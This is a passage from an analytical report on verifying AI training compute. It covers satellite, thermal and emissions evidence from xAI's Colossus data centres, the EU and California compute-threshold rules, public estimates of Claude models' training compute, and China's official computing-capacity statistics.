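The October image also covered only one of the company's sites. By 29 August 2025, 18 turbines without air permits stood in Southaven, Mississippi, about 8 kilometres from Colossus and just across the state line. They powered the company's second data centre, Colossus 2. Together, the two sites had at least 30 turbines that October, compared with 35 at Colossus in March. The company may have moved some turbines from Colossus to Southaven or brought in others. Either way, an analyst who watched only Colossus would have overestimated how much the company had changed its behaviour.

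The number of turbines at Southaven kept growing and repeatedly exceeded the company's stated plans. On 18 August 2025, a consultant told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company planned to have 16 temporary turbines. On 6 September the consultant raised the plan to 17, although 18 were already there. The site had 27 turbines by 6 January 2026, 57 by 9 May and 60 in June. Pallone takes these counts from court exhibits, including a declaration filed by the company. The counts are good evidence because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many turbines it had installed without permits.

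Counting turbines gives only a rough idea of their power. The 60 turbines at Southaven can generate at least 1,445 megawatts, an average of about 24 each. The first 16 in Memphis could generate 105 megawatts, an average of 6.6 each. Applying the Memphis average to Southaven would give about 400 megawatts, little more than a quarter of its actual capacity.

The legal dispute is again about whether the turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator classes them as mobile because they sit on trailers, and temporarily exempts them from permits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reaffirmed in a new rule that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution. The Mississippi regulator replied that the rule did not change its decision. The state later approved a separate set of 41 turbines for a permanent power plant, but that permit does not cover the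 temporary ones.

The NAACP sued the company in April 2026, when the site had 27 turbines. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports that the NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation. In June the US Department of Justice intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and national security. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, reports in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* that a federal judge rejected the government's attempt in October. On 30 October it announced that the court had also denied the company's motion to dismiss. The lawsuit can continue, but the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

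### Substations, cooling and the utility's figures

The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), has published figures for the grid power supplied to Colossus, which can be used to check estimates made from images. In July 2024 MLGW marked two substations on a satellite picture and gave their capacities as 8 megawatts for the existing one in the northeast and 150 megawatts for a future one in the northwest.

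The Federation of American Scientists later identified a third substation, in the southeast. It was about the same size as the northwestern one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. These estimates match figures from the utility, MLGW. In May 2025 MLGW reported that the site was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and that the utility was building another substation to supply a further 150.

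This match is weaker evidence than it appears. The image used is from October 2025, five months after MLGW published the answer, so the test was not blind. The analyst also needed the utility's figure for one substation to estimate the other. Without it, the image would have shown only that the two substations were about the same size. The Federation of American Scientists calls the method "only marginally accurate" because the northwestern substation was supplying 142 megawatts instead of 150. But that criticism compares a capacity with the amount being supplied, which need not be equal.

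The cooling equipment gives a much less precise estimate. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations put the site at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The expected grid supply of 300 megawatts falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The Federation's analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this part of the report is not an independent review of the method.

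The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of chips at 200,000, which allows another rough check. At 150 megawatts, the site would have 750 watts per chip. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts by itself, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the server or for cooling. At 300 megawatts, the site would have 1,500 watts per chip, which is much more plausible. If all the chips were in place in spring 2025, the 150 megawatts from the grid could not have run them at full power, and the turbines must have supplied much of the rest.

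None of these figures is a measurement of how much power the site was using on a particular day.

### Using thermal images to see which turbines are running

An ordinary photograph shows that a turbine is present but usually not whether it is running. A thermal camera can show whether it is running because it records infrared radiation, which objects give off more strongly the hotter they are. A running turbine releases exhaust gas at several hundred degrees Celsius, so its stack looks clearly hotter than an idle turbine's.

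In Memphis, thermal images settled a disagreement about how many turbines were running. Local officials said that the company was running only 15 of its 35 turbines, but the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported that the images showed nearly all of them in operation. The law centre was campaigning against the site, but others could examine the images, whereas the officials had only asserted their figure.

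Journalists used the same method at Southaven. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal footage that a reporter took with a drone in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling. Several experts examined the footage, which showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. Public records showed that the company had used 18 since November. The two figures are compatible because a thermal image shows only the turbines that are hot at that moment, so it gives a minimum for the number used over a longer period.

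The drone also filmed some of the permitted turbines running at the first Colossus site. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, had described them as a "secondary emergency backup power source". The footage doesn't disprove this, since operators test backup turbines and use them when the grid is short of power. Showing that the turbines regularly supplied electricity would require repeated images or the operating records.

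Epoch AI similarly uses thermal drone footage to determine when a data centre has started operating and to identify its equipment. Drones can fly close enough to film individual machines, but someone has to bring one to the site, which is easy in Mississippi but may be impossible in a country that does not want the site examined.

Thermal satellites can reach such places, but they show less detail. A roof of 50,000 square metres would cover about 4,100 pixels in an image from SatVu's HotSat-2 and five in a Landsat 8 thermal image. HotSat-2's resolution is enough to distinguish a warm building from a cold one beside it, and probably to pick out groups of cooling units. A turbine's exhaust stack may be narrower than one pixel, and its heat would then blend with that of the surrounding ground.

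SatVu claims much more in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), telling investors that thermal images can reveal when a data centre starts operating, often "days or weeks before public announcements". It also suggests using the images to check whether an operator's claimed capacity is consistent with the heat they show. The first claim is plausible, because cooling equipment should look warmer once it starts running. SatVu offers no comparison with meter readings to support the second. As its example, it uses an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, to show that analysts can tell which equipment is active.

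The page dates from January 2026, before HotSat-2's launch that March, so none of its claims can be based on results from that satellite. It advertises monitoring around the clock, "regardless of weather". But a single satellite can image a site only when it passes overhead, and thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

### Why heat does not give the number of megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses becomes heat, so it might seem that a sufficiently good thermal camera could measure the power. A simple calculation shows why this is so difficult. Suppose a data centre uses 150 megawatts and has a flat roof of 50,000 square metres. The surroundings are at 27°C and the roof is 5 degrees warmer. The extra heat that the roof radiates is:

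Extra radiation = emissivity × σ × area × (T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)

T₁ and T₀ are the temperatures of the roof and the surroundings, here 305 and 300 kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Emissivity is how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and 0.95 is typical for roofing.

- Per square metre: 0.95 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × (305⁴ − 300⁴) = about 30 watts
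- Whole roof: 30 × 50,000 = 1.5 million watts, or 1.5 megawatts

The extra radiation is 1 percent of the 150 megawatts. Wind carries perhaps a few more megawatts from the roof, but nearly all the heat leaves through the cooling equipment, in moving air or water vapour. A thermal camera mainly records the temperature of solid surfaces, so it misses most of this heat.

Multiplying the radiated heat by 100 to estimate the total would also multiply any measurement error by 100. If the measured roof temperature were wrong by 1 degree, the estimate of the load would change by about 30 megawatts. Sunlight could cause a larger error, because it delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre at midday. If the roof became dirty and absorbed an extra 10 percent of that, it would take in another 5 megawatts, more than three times the radiation the analyst was trying to measure. Taking images before dawn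 would reduce this problem, but a roof's temperature also depends on its insulation, which differs from one building to the next.

Looking at the cooling units instead of the roof helps less than one might expect. For a unit that blows air over warm coils:

Heat removed = volume of air per second × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 degree takes about 1,200 joules. To carry away 150 megawatts with air that warms by 10 degrees, the fans have to move 12,500 cubic metres a second. At half the load, they could run at half the speed, and the air would still warm by 10 degrees. The coils might then look almost as hot as they did at 150 megawatts. Cooling towers are even harder to measure by temperature because most of the heat leaves as water vapour. To remove 150 megawatts, they would have to evaporate about 60 litres of water a second.

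Thermal images can still give a rough estimate of a site's load in some cases. If an operator switches whole cooling units on and off as demand changes, an analyst can count the warm ones. With 40 of 100 identical units running, the site is probably using well under half of its capacity. But if the operator keeps all 100 running at reduced speed, the count can't be used to estimate the load.

Calibration is the obvious remedy. Researchers would take thermal images of a data centre at several known loads, fit a formula relating the images to the meter readings, and test it on other sites before seeing their meter readings. The formula would have to account for the weather and the type of cooling, and researchers would have to retest it whenever operators changed how they ran their equipment.

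### Nitrogen dioxide from the turbines

Pollution is another possible sign of activity at data centres that generate their own electricity. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can detect much as they detected sulphur dioxide around Chinese coal plants.

Southaven's emissions could be large enough for this. According to Pallone, the Colossus 2 turbines could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, though this figure is a calculation of potential emissions, not a measurement of actual ones. An analysis filed in the lawsuit ranks the turbines as the largest source of pollution in the Memphis area, five times the size of the next largest, the airport.

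The number of turbines at the site rose from 27 to 57 between 24 March and 9 May 2026. A researcher could compare satellite readings from before and after the increase, allowing for wind and season, to see whether emissions also rose. Other sources nearby would complicate the comparison. The study of Chinese plants averaged readings within 35 kilometres of each plant, and a circle of that radius around Southaven would also include the first Colossus site, Memphis airport, a refinery and a power plant.

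Even a clear plume would be a poor measure of how much electricity the turbines generate. If the company fitted equipment that removed 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides, the plume would shrink to a tenth while the turbines produced nearly the same power. An analyst who did not know about the new equipment might conclude that most of the turbines had stopped.

### What an electricity meter adds

An electricity meter directly measures the energy that passes through it, while thermal and pollution images can only suggest how much a site uses. Meters usually record this at least once an hour, so an inspector with the readings could see both the peak load and how steadily the site was running. MLGW's public statements give the power available to the site from the grid but no hourly readings.

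An accurate grid meter can also miss much of a site's consumption. In spring 2025, MLGW was supplying Colossus with 150 megawatts, while up to 35 turbines on the site generated additional power that the utility's electricity meters would not have recorded. The turbines at Southaven could generate nearly ten times the power Colossus was then receiving from the grid.

An inspector would therefore need readings from every source of power, and images are a good way to check that the list of sources is complete. If the operator declares two grid connections and no generators, but a photograph shows a third substation or a row of exhaust stacks, the inspector would have reason to ask about them. The inspector would still have to trust the readings. An outside company controls a utility's meter, but the operator may control the meters on the data centre's own turbines, just as the Chinese coal plants'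 operators controlled the chimney instruments. Gas bills would provide a separate check, because a turbine's fuel use limits how much electricity it can have produced.

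## Declared training compute: what a facility's size does and does not show

Even complete meter readings would show only how much electricity a data centre used, but the laws on advanced AI depend on the total number of operations a developer used to train one model. A site's size sets an upper limit on that number but no useful lower limit, because the same chips can also serve users, run experiments or sit idle.

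### Who has to declare training compute

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class once the developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The developer can argue in the notification that the model does not pose such a risk.

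The Act also requires developers to record training compute in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not have to include their FLOP totals. Regulators can therefore obtain figures that outsiders usually cannot.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the California Department of Technology, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower examples), reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own attempts) or other material changes. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The strictest duties apply to frontier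 developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release each new frontier model, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The report must include the release date and intended uses, but it does not have to include training compute. Developers therefore declare compute only by implication, since a frontier developer that releases a model without a report is treating it as below the compute threshold.

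The law also leaves out compute providers, the companies best placed to confirm a declaration, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, also covered compute providers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while empowering government bodies to check it. The threshold itself is hard to check, and the legislators seem to have expected this. The law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The first review is due on 1 January 2027. California's official page for these reviews, *Report Section 22757.14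 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026.

California may soon ask for more than disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations from November, including independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training. An auditor with that access could check a compute total against the developer's records, but the recommendations are not yet law.

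### How developers calculate the total

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The calculation from the model is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta reported that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta published. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those.

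The hardware-based calculation of training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for one another.

Developers have the records for both calculations and can check one against the other. Outsiders rarely know how many parameters a commercial model has or how many tokens it was trained on, and satellite images can help only with the hardware calculation.

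### The ceiling that a facility sets

Training compute cannot exceed what the available chips could have done in the time:

Training compute ≤ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site holds 200,000 H100-equivalents and assumes 35 percent utilisation. Each H100-equivalent can perform 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit number format.

- Speed achieved: 200,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.39 × 10^20 FLOP/s
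- Time to reach 10^25 FLOP: about 20 hours
- Time to reach 10^26 FLOP: about 8.4 days
- Total after 90 days: 1.08 × 10^27 FLOP

A limit calculated with 35 percent utilisation is not strict, because a skilled developer might achieve more. To prove a declaration impossible, the analyst should assume 100 percent utilisation and allow for error in the number of chips. Epoch AI's usual margin is a factor of 1.4, so the site could well hold 280,000 H100-equivalents.

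| Assumptions for a 90-day run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 200,000 H100-equivalents, 16-bit format, 35% utilisation | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 200,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit format, 35% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 200,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit format, 100% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 280,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit format, 100% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^27 |

If the developer declared 6 × 10^27 FLOP for a 90-day run at this site alone, the analyst could reject the figure with some confidence. A figure of 2 × 10^27 would be possible, but it would imply unusually high utilisation or more chips than the analyst thought. A figure of 9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, would be about 8 percent of what the site could do in that time at 35 percent utilisation, and the developer could easily have used the other 92 percent for something else.

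The ceiling is therefore most useful for catching overstated figures, while regulators worry mainly about understated ones. A developer could train at full speed for 30 days and declare only the first week, and the building would look the same from above.

The maximum training compute at larger sites is even further above the legal thresholds. Colossus 2, with an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 27 hours at 35 percent utilisation. In 90 days it could reach nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or nearly 80 times that threshold.

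### Anthropic's statement about Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders could compare this statement with their own public estimates, which Kaplan said had typically been too high.

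Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. It was not a report to a regulator. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a reader posting as backslashN (2026) quotes a further remark from the article that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The reader also reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

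Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov revised the assumptions in a reply to backslashN. The table gives both versions. The token counts and totals follow from the other figures and the formula above.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
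| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing capacity used | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

None of these assumptions came from a direct observation of the training run. Nesov inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and the likely cost of serving customers. If the chips serving users achieve less of their peak performance than Nesov first thought, serving each customer costs more, and a smaller model is enough to explain the same price. Another post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, assumes that Anthropic designed Opus 4 for a particular system of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and uses the slow speed and high price of early versions as evidence that those systems were not yet available.

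Each step is reasonable, but the errors multiply. Reducing the parameters by about a third and halving the tokens per parameter cut the total to a quarter, because the number of tokens also depends on the number of parameters. The revised guess does not confirm Kaplan's statement, since Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it.

Satellite images could not have shown which of the two versions was correct. At the 1,500 watts per chip calculated for Colossus, 50,000 H100s need about 75 megawatts and 25,000 need about 38. Either cluster would fit inside a single building at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. A tenth of that capacity could exceed 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

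Another public estimate, based on the supply of chips, put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumed three months of training on 300 megawatts of chips, equal to about 200,000 H100s, at 40 percent utilisation. Such an estimate works like the ceiling formula, with an added guess about how much of the supply went into one model. If the company used a tenth of the assumed share, the estimate is ten times too high.

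Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so it does not refute the figure for Mythos or show that no frontier model needs more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably used more than that, and that several versions of Opus used less.

Forecasts of how many models would pass the threshold may also have been too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. It based the projection on investment and on how developers would divide their compute among models. One company's statement suggests that a developer with plenty of chips may still train most of its models below the threshold, but it is not enough to show that the projected total was wrong.

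If Kaplan's figures are right, many of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to frontier models, though the company may publish similar information anyway. Someone checking compliance from outside would need to know whether Opus used 7 × 10^25 FLOP or 3 × 10^26, since these fall on either side of the threshold, and that can be settled only from Anthropic's records.

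### Training and the other uses of the chips

A single training run can be a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 million H100-hours at 35 percent utilisation. At $2 an hour, the run costs $80 million, less than 1 percent of that quarter's spending.

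This makes Kaplan's statement more plausible than it might seem for a company with so many chips. It also shows why total capacity is weak evidence of how much compute went into one model. Anthropic could have trained a model with 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP that quarter, and the difference would have been under 4 percent of its spending.

Most of the rest goes to serving users, running experiments and generating artificial training data, for example by having one model solve problems so that another can learn from the solutions.

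Generating data is the hardest of these uses to classify. A developer might train a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then use its answers to train a smaller one with 8 × 10^25. California's definition counts the original run and later changes to the model, but it does not mention compute spent on another model that supplied the training data. The small model is below the threshold if that compute is excluded, but including it brings the total to 3.8 × 10^26, nearly four times the threshold. The developer could honestly declare the lower figure, and even an inspector with access to every chip would still have to decide which rule applied.

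Companies have started to publish some information about how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators see internal data. That access would matter more than the published shares, because nothing visible from outside a data centre could show that the shares were wrong.

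*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which uses of compute a law or voluntary agreement should restrict. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and that lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They would leave out some safety research and product development, but acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

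They also mention the much simpler option of counting everything an AI company does with its chips, but reject it because it would discourage safety research and limit public access to models. But outside observers could check this option best, because an estimate of total capacity would bear directly on the regulated quantity and they would not have to separate one use from another.

### Shared sites and runs across several sites

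A site's compute ceiling applies to all its users together. At 35 percent utilisation, a site with 200,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If three developers each rent a third of it, each can reach about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so an analyst who assumed that one of them had the whole site would set that developer's ceiling three times too high. Cloud contracts can also change from month to month without any change to the building. A large site may not be used for frontier AI at all, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to other uses.

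Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites regularly exchange corrections to the model to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, each exchange is about 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 terabits a second can send that in 1.6 seconds, a short delay if the chips work for 30 seconds between exchanges. With slower connections, the developer can exchange corrections less often, though this may make the training less effective.

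Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Satellite images show the buildings but not the capacity of the fibre-optic cables between them or whether chips at different sites are working on the same model.

This makes the ceiling less useful even for detecting exaggeration. If a developer declares 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the analyst knows of one site that could have supplied 10^27, the rest may have come from two other sites. To refute the declaration, the analyst needs a complete list of everywhere the developer owns or rents chips. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so sites missing from it could easily make up the difference.

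Splitting a run across small sites could also help a developer stay unnoticed. Twelve sites with 2,000 H100-equivalents each would need about 3 megawatts apiece, and the image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe missed every data centre that small in its test. Together, the sites could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days if the connections between them caused no delay. Real connections would make the run longer, but the developer might accept that.

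### New chips and smaller number formats

Replacing the chips in an existing building raises the ceiling on its training compute but changes the outside little. Suppose an operator installs new chips that do twice as much work per watt as the old ones. The site can then do twice as many operations on the same power, so the cooling units and the substation can stay as they are. An analyst who assumed the chips dated from the building's opening would set the ceiling too low, and an honest developer's declaration could appear impossible.

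Even when everybody agrees on the chips, the total is ambiguous because it depends on the number format. Computers can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, 200,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in 8.4 days with 8-bit numbers and in 16.7 days with 16-bit numbers. California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between formats, so switching to 8-bit numbers would let a developer reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips.

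Nvidia's newer Rubin chips widen this gap. According to Nesov, Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit ones, while older chips are twice as fast. An analyst who wrongly assumed the 8-bit format for a run on Rubin chips would overestimate the total by a factor of 4.4, which is more than the error Epoch AI normally expects in its power estimates. The number format also affected Nesov's revised guess for Opus, which fell to a quarter of the original because the number of chips fell by half and the switch to 16-bit numbers halved the total again.

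### Why compute reveals less about capability over time

Legislators chose compute thresholds because models trained with more operations had usually been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the total before testing the model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the number needed falls by a factor of about six each year.

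At that rate, a given capability requires a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. The table starts with the 90-day run on 200,000 H100-equivalents and shows what the same capability would require later if the gains continued and applied equally to runs of every size. The chips stay the same throughout, at 1,500 watts per H100.

| Years later | Training compute | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power |
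|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 200,000 | 300 MW |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 50 MW |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,600 | 8 MW |
| 3 | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 930 | 1.4 MW |

After two years the run would no longer exceed California's threshold, and after three it would no longer exceed the EU's. The facility, once among the easiest kinds to recognise, would also have shrunk to one that might share a building with offices. More efficient chips would further reduce the power it needs.

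The real decline may be slower, because future gains may fall below the past average and some methods may help large runs more than small ones. The companies that discover the best methods also keep many of them secret, so a new competitor with 8 megawatts would not automatically have them. If the gain were threefold a year instead of sixfold, the run in the table would still drop below 10^26 FLOP, but later, a little over two years after the start.

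Kaplan's article similarly attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports some of the article's evidence. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning after pretraining probably explains much of the difference.

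These scores are evidence about pretraining loss, not total compute, which also includes reinforcement learning. The companies measured loss on different data, so comparisons between them are less reliable. But the scores show that how a developer divides its compute can matter as well as how much it uses, so two models with the same declared total could differ substantially in what they can do.

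Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a model improved because of better methods or more compute. Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details private. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, suggests that larger training runs probably contributed too, and quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic might have enlarged or improved the pretraining stage. A satellite count of Anthropic's chips could not have shown how much each factor contributed, because the company was using more chips and better methods at the same time.

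### What facility size can still establish

Facility size can support a low declaration when the developer has too few chips to have used more compute. At 35 percent utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 18,600 H100-equivalents, or 28 megawatts at 1,500 watts each. A developer with 5 megawatts of the same hardware would need about 500 days. If that developer declares that a model trained over three months used less than 10^26 FLOP, the size of its data centre is good evidence for the claim, provided the developer did not rent chips elsewhere.

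The same calculation for the EU's threshold gives only about 1,900 H100-equivalents and 2.8 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres are larger than that, so the images would rule out almost no developers. Facility size is a much better screen for California's threshold than for the EU's, and it is better still for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, where a 90-day run would need about 280 megawatts. Few sites in the world have that much power, and Epoch AI already tracks many of them.

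Images also provide early warning, because land clearing, substations and cooling equipment are visible long before training starts. A regulator who sees a company preparing a site for a million H100-equivalents can ask about its plans a year ahead, though the images cannot show which models it will train. The declarations required by law come much later, when the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold.

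A facility's size affects research as well as the final training run. Kaplan argues that better methods have driven recent progress in AI, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to discover those methods, and a company with more chips can test more ideas. A regulator concerned about the pace of AI development might therefore care more about a company's total capacity than about the FLOP total of any one model. Satellite estimates are best at measuring total capacity.

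BackslashN and Nesov disagree about how much the low Claude figures weaken compute monitoring. BackslashN called the figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring, since trailing developers might soon build dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and methods found since make training about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

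Nesov's reply is reasonable for now, because a 90-day run of that size still takes about 28 megawatts of H100s, which gives analysts a fair chance of recognising the site. But both of its inputs are guesses. If training efficiency improved by another factor of six, the run would need about 5 megawatts, and satellite images alone would probably not find the facility.

The largest developers may become easier to track even as small projects become harder to find. Epoch AI expects that the top companies could hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips and builds data centres, and the construction is visible from orbit.

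## Undeclared facilities: China's computing totals and proposals for treaty verification

China's industry ministry regularly announces the country's total "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips that train and run AI models. This total is the closest equivalent in AI to a national forest statistic. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that the United States has no single comparable figure because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards.

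Checking China's computing total raises the same questions about definitions and methods as checking a country's forest area. A treaty limiting AI would also have to deal with data centres that a government left out of its total, which other countries would first have to find.

### How the ministry arrives at its total

Zhou and Zhao (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* that China had 2,592 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s) of intelligent computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier. The ministry aims to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

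The September announcement doesn't state a number format, but earlier figures suggest it was 16-bit. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), citing the ministry, put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. By June 2025 the figure was 788 EFLOPS, which Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels as 16-bit. China can't have added nearly eight times its existing AI capacity in six months. The ministry more likely switched from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones, which chips perform faster.

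The current figures seem to belong to the newer series. The ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177 percent from a year earlier. That implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, almost exactly the figure that Tao labels as 16-bit.

Comparing computing totals in different formats can exaggerate the difference between them. The headline in The Star comes from comparing an official total of 1,882 EFLOPS, published in April 2026, with the total for Chinese machines in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a more demanding format, in which the chips behind the official total would reach only about 120 to 230 EFLOPS. That is still hundreds of times the Top500 figure, but the ranking never covered every machine, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced ones.

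The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), described one way to compile such totals in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). CAICT estimated the world's AI computing capacity by multiplying the number of AI chips shipped each year by their average speed. It added up the latest six years, assuming that equipment lasts that long, and converted the result to its 32-bit equivalent. Because the method counts shipments, the total includes any chips not in use.

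Counting what data centres contain gives a lower total than counting equipment shipped. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a later report on the same index, gives two totals for all computing in 2023, 435 EFLOPS for equipment shipped and 230 EFLOPS for infrastructure. The ministry's total for all computing a year later was 280 EFLOPS, so that figure is probably based on the infrastructure count. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it now monitors computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). It is unclear how much of the published total comes from that monitoring.

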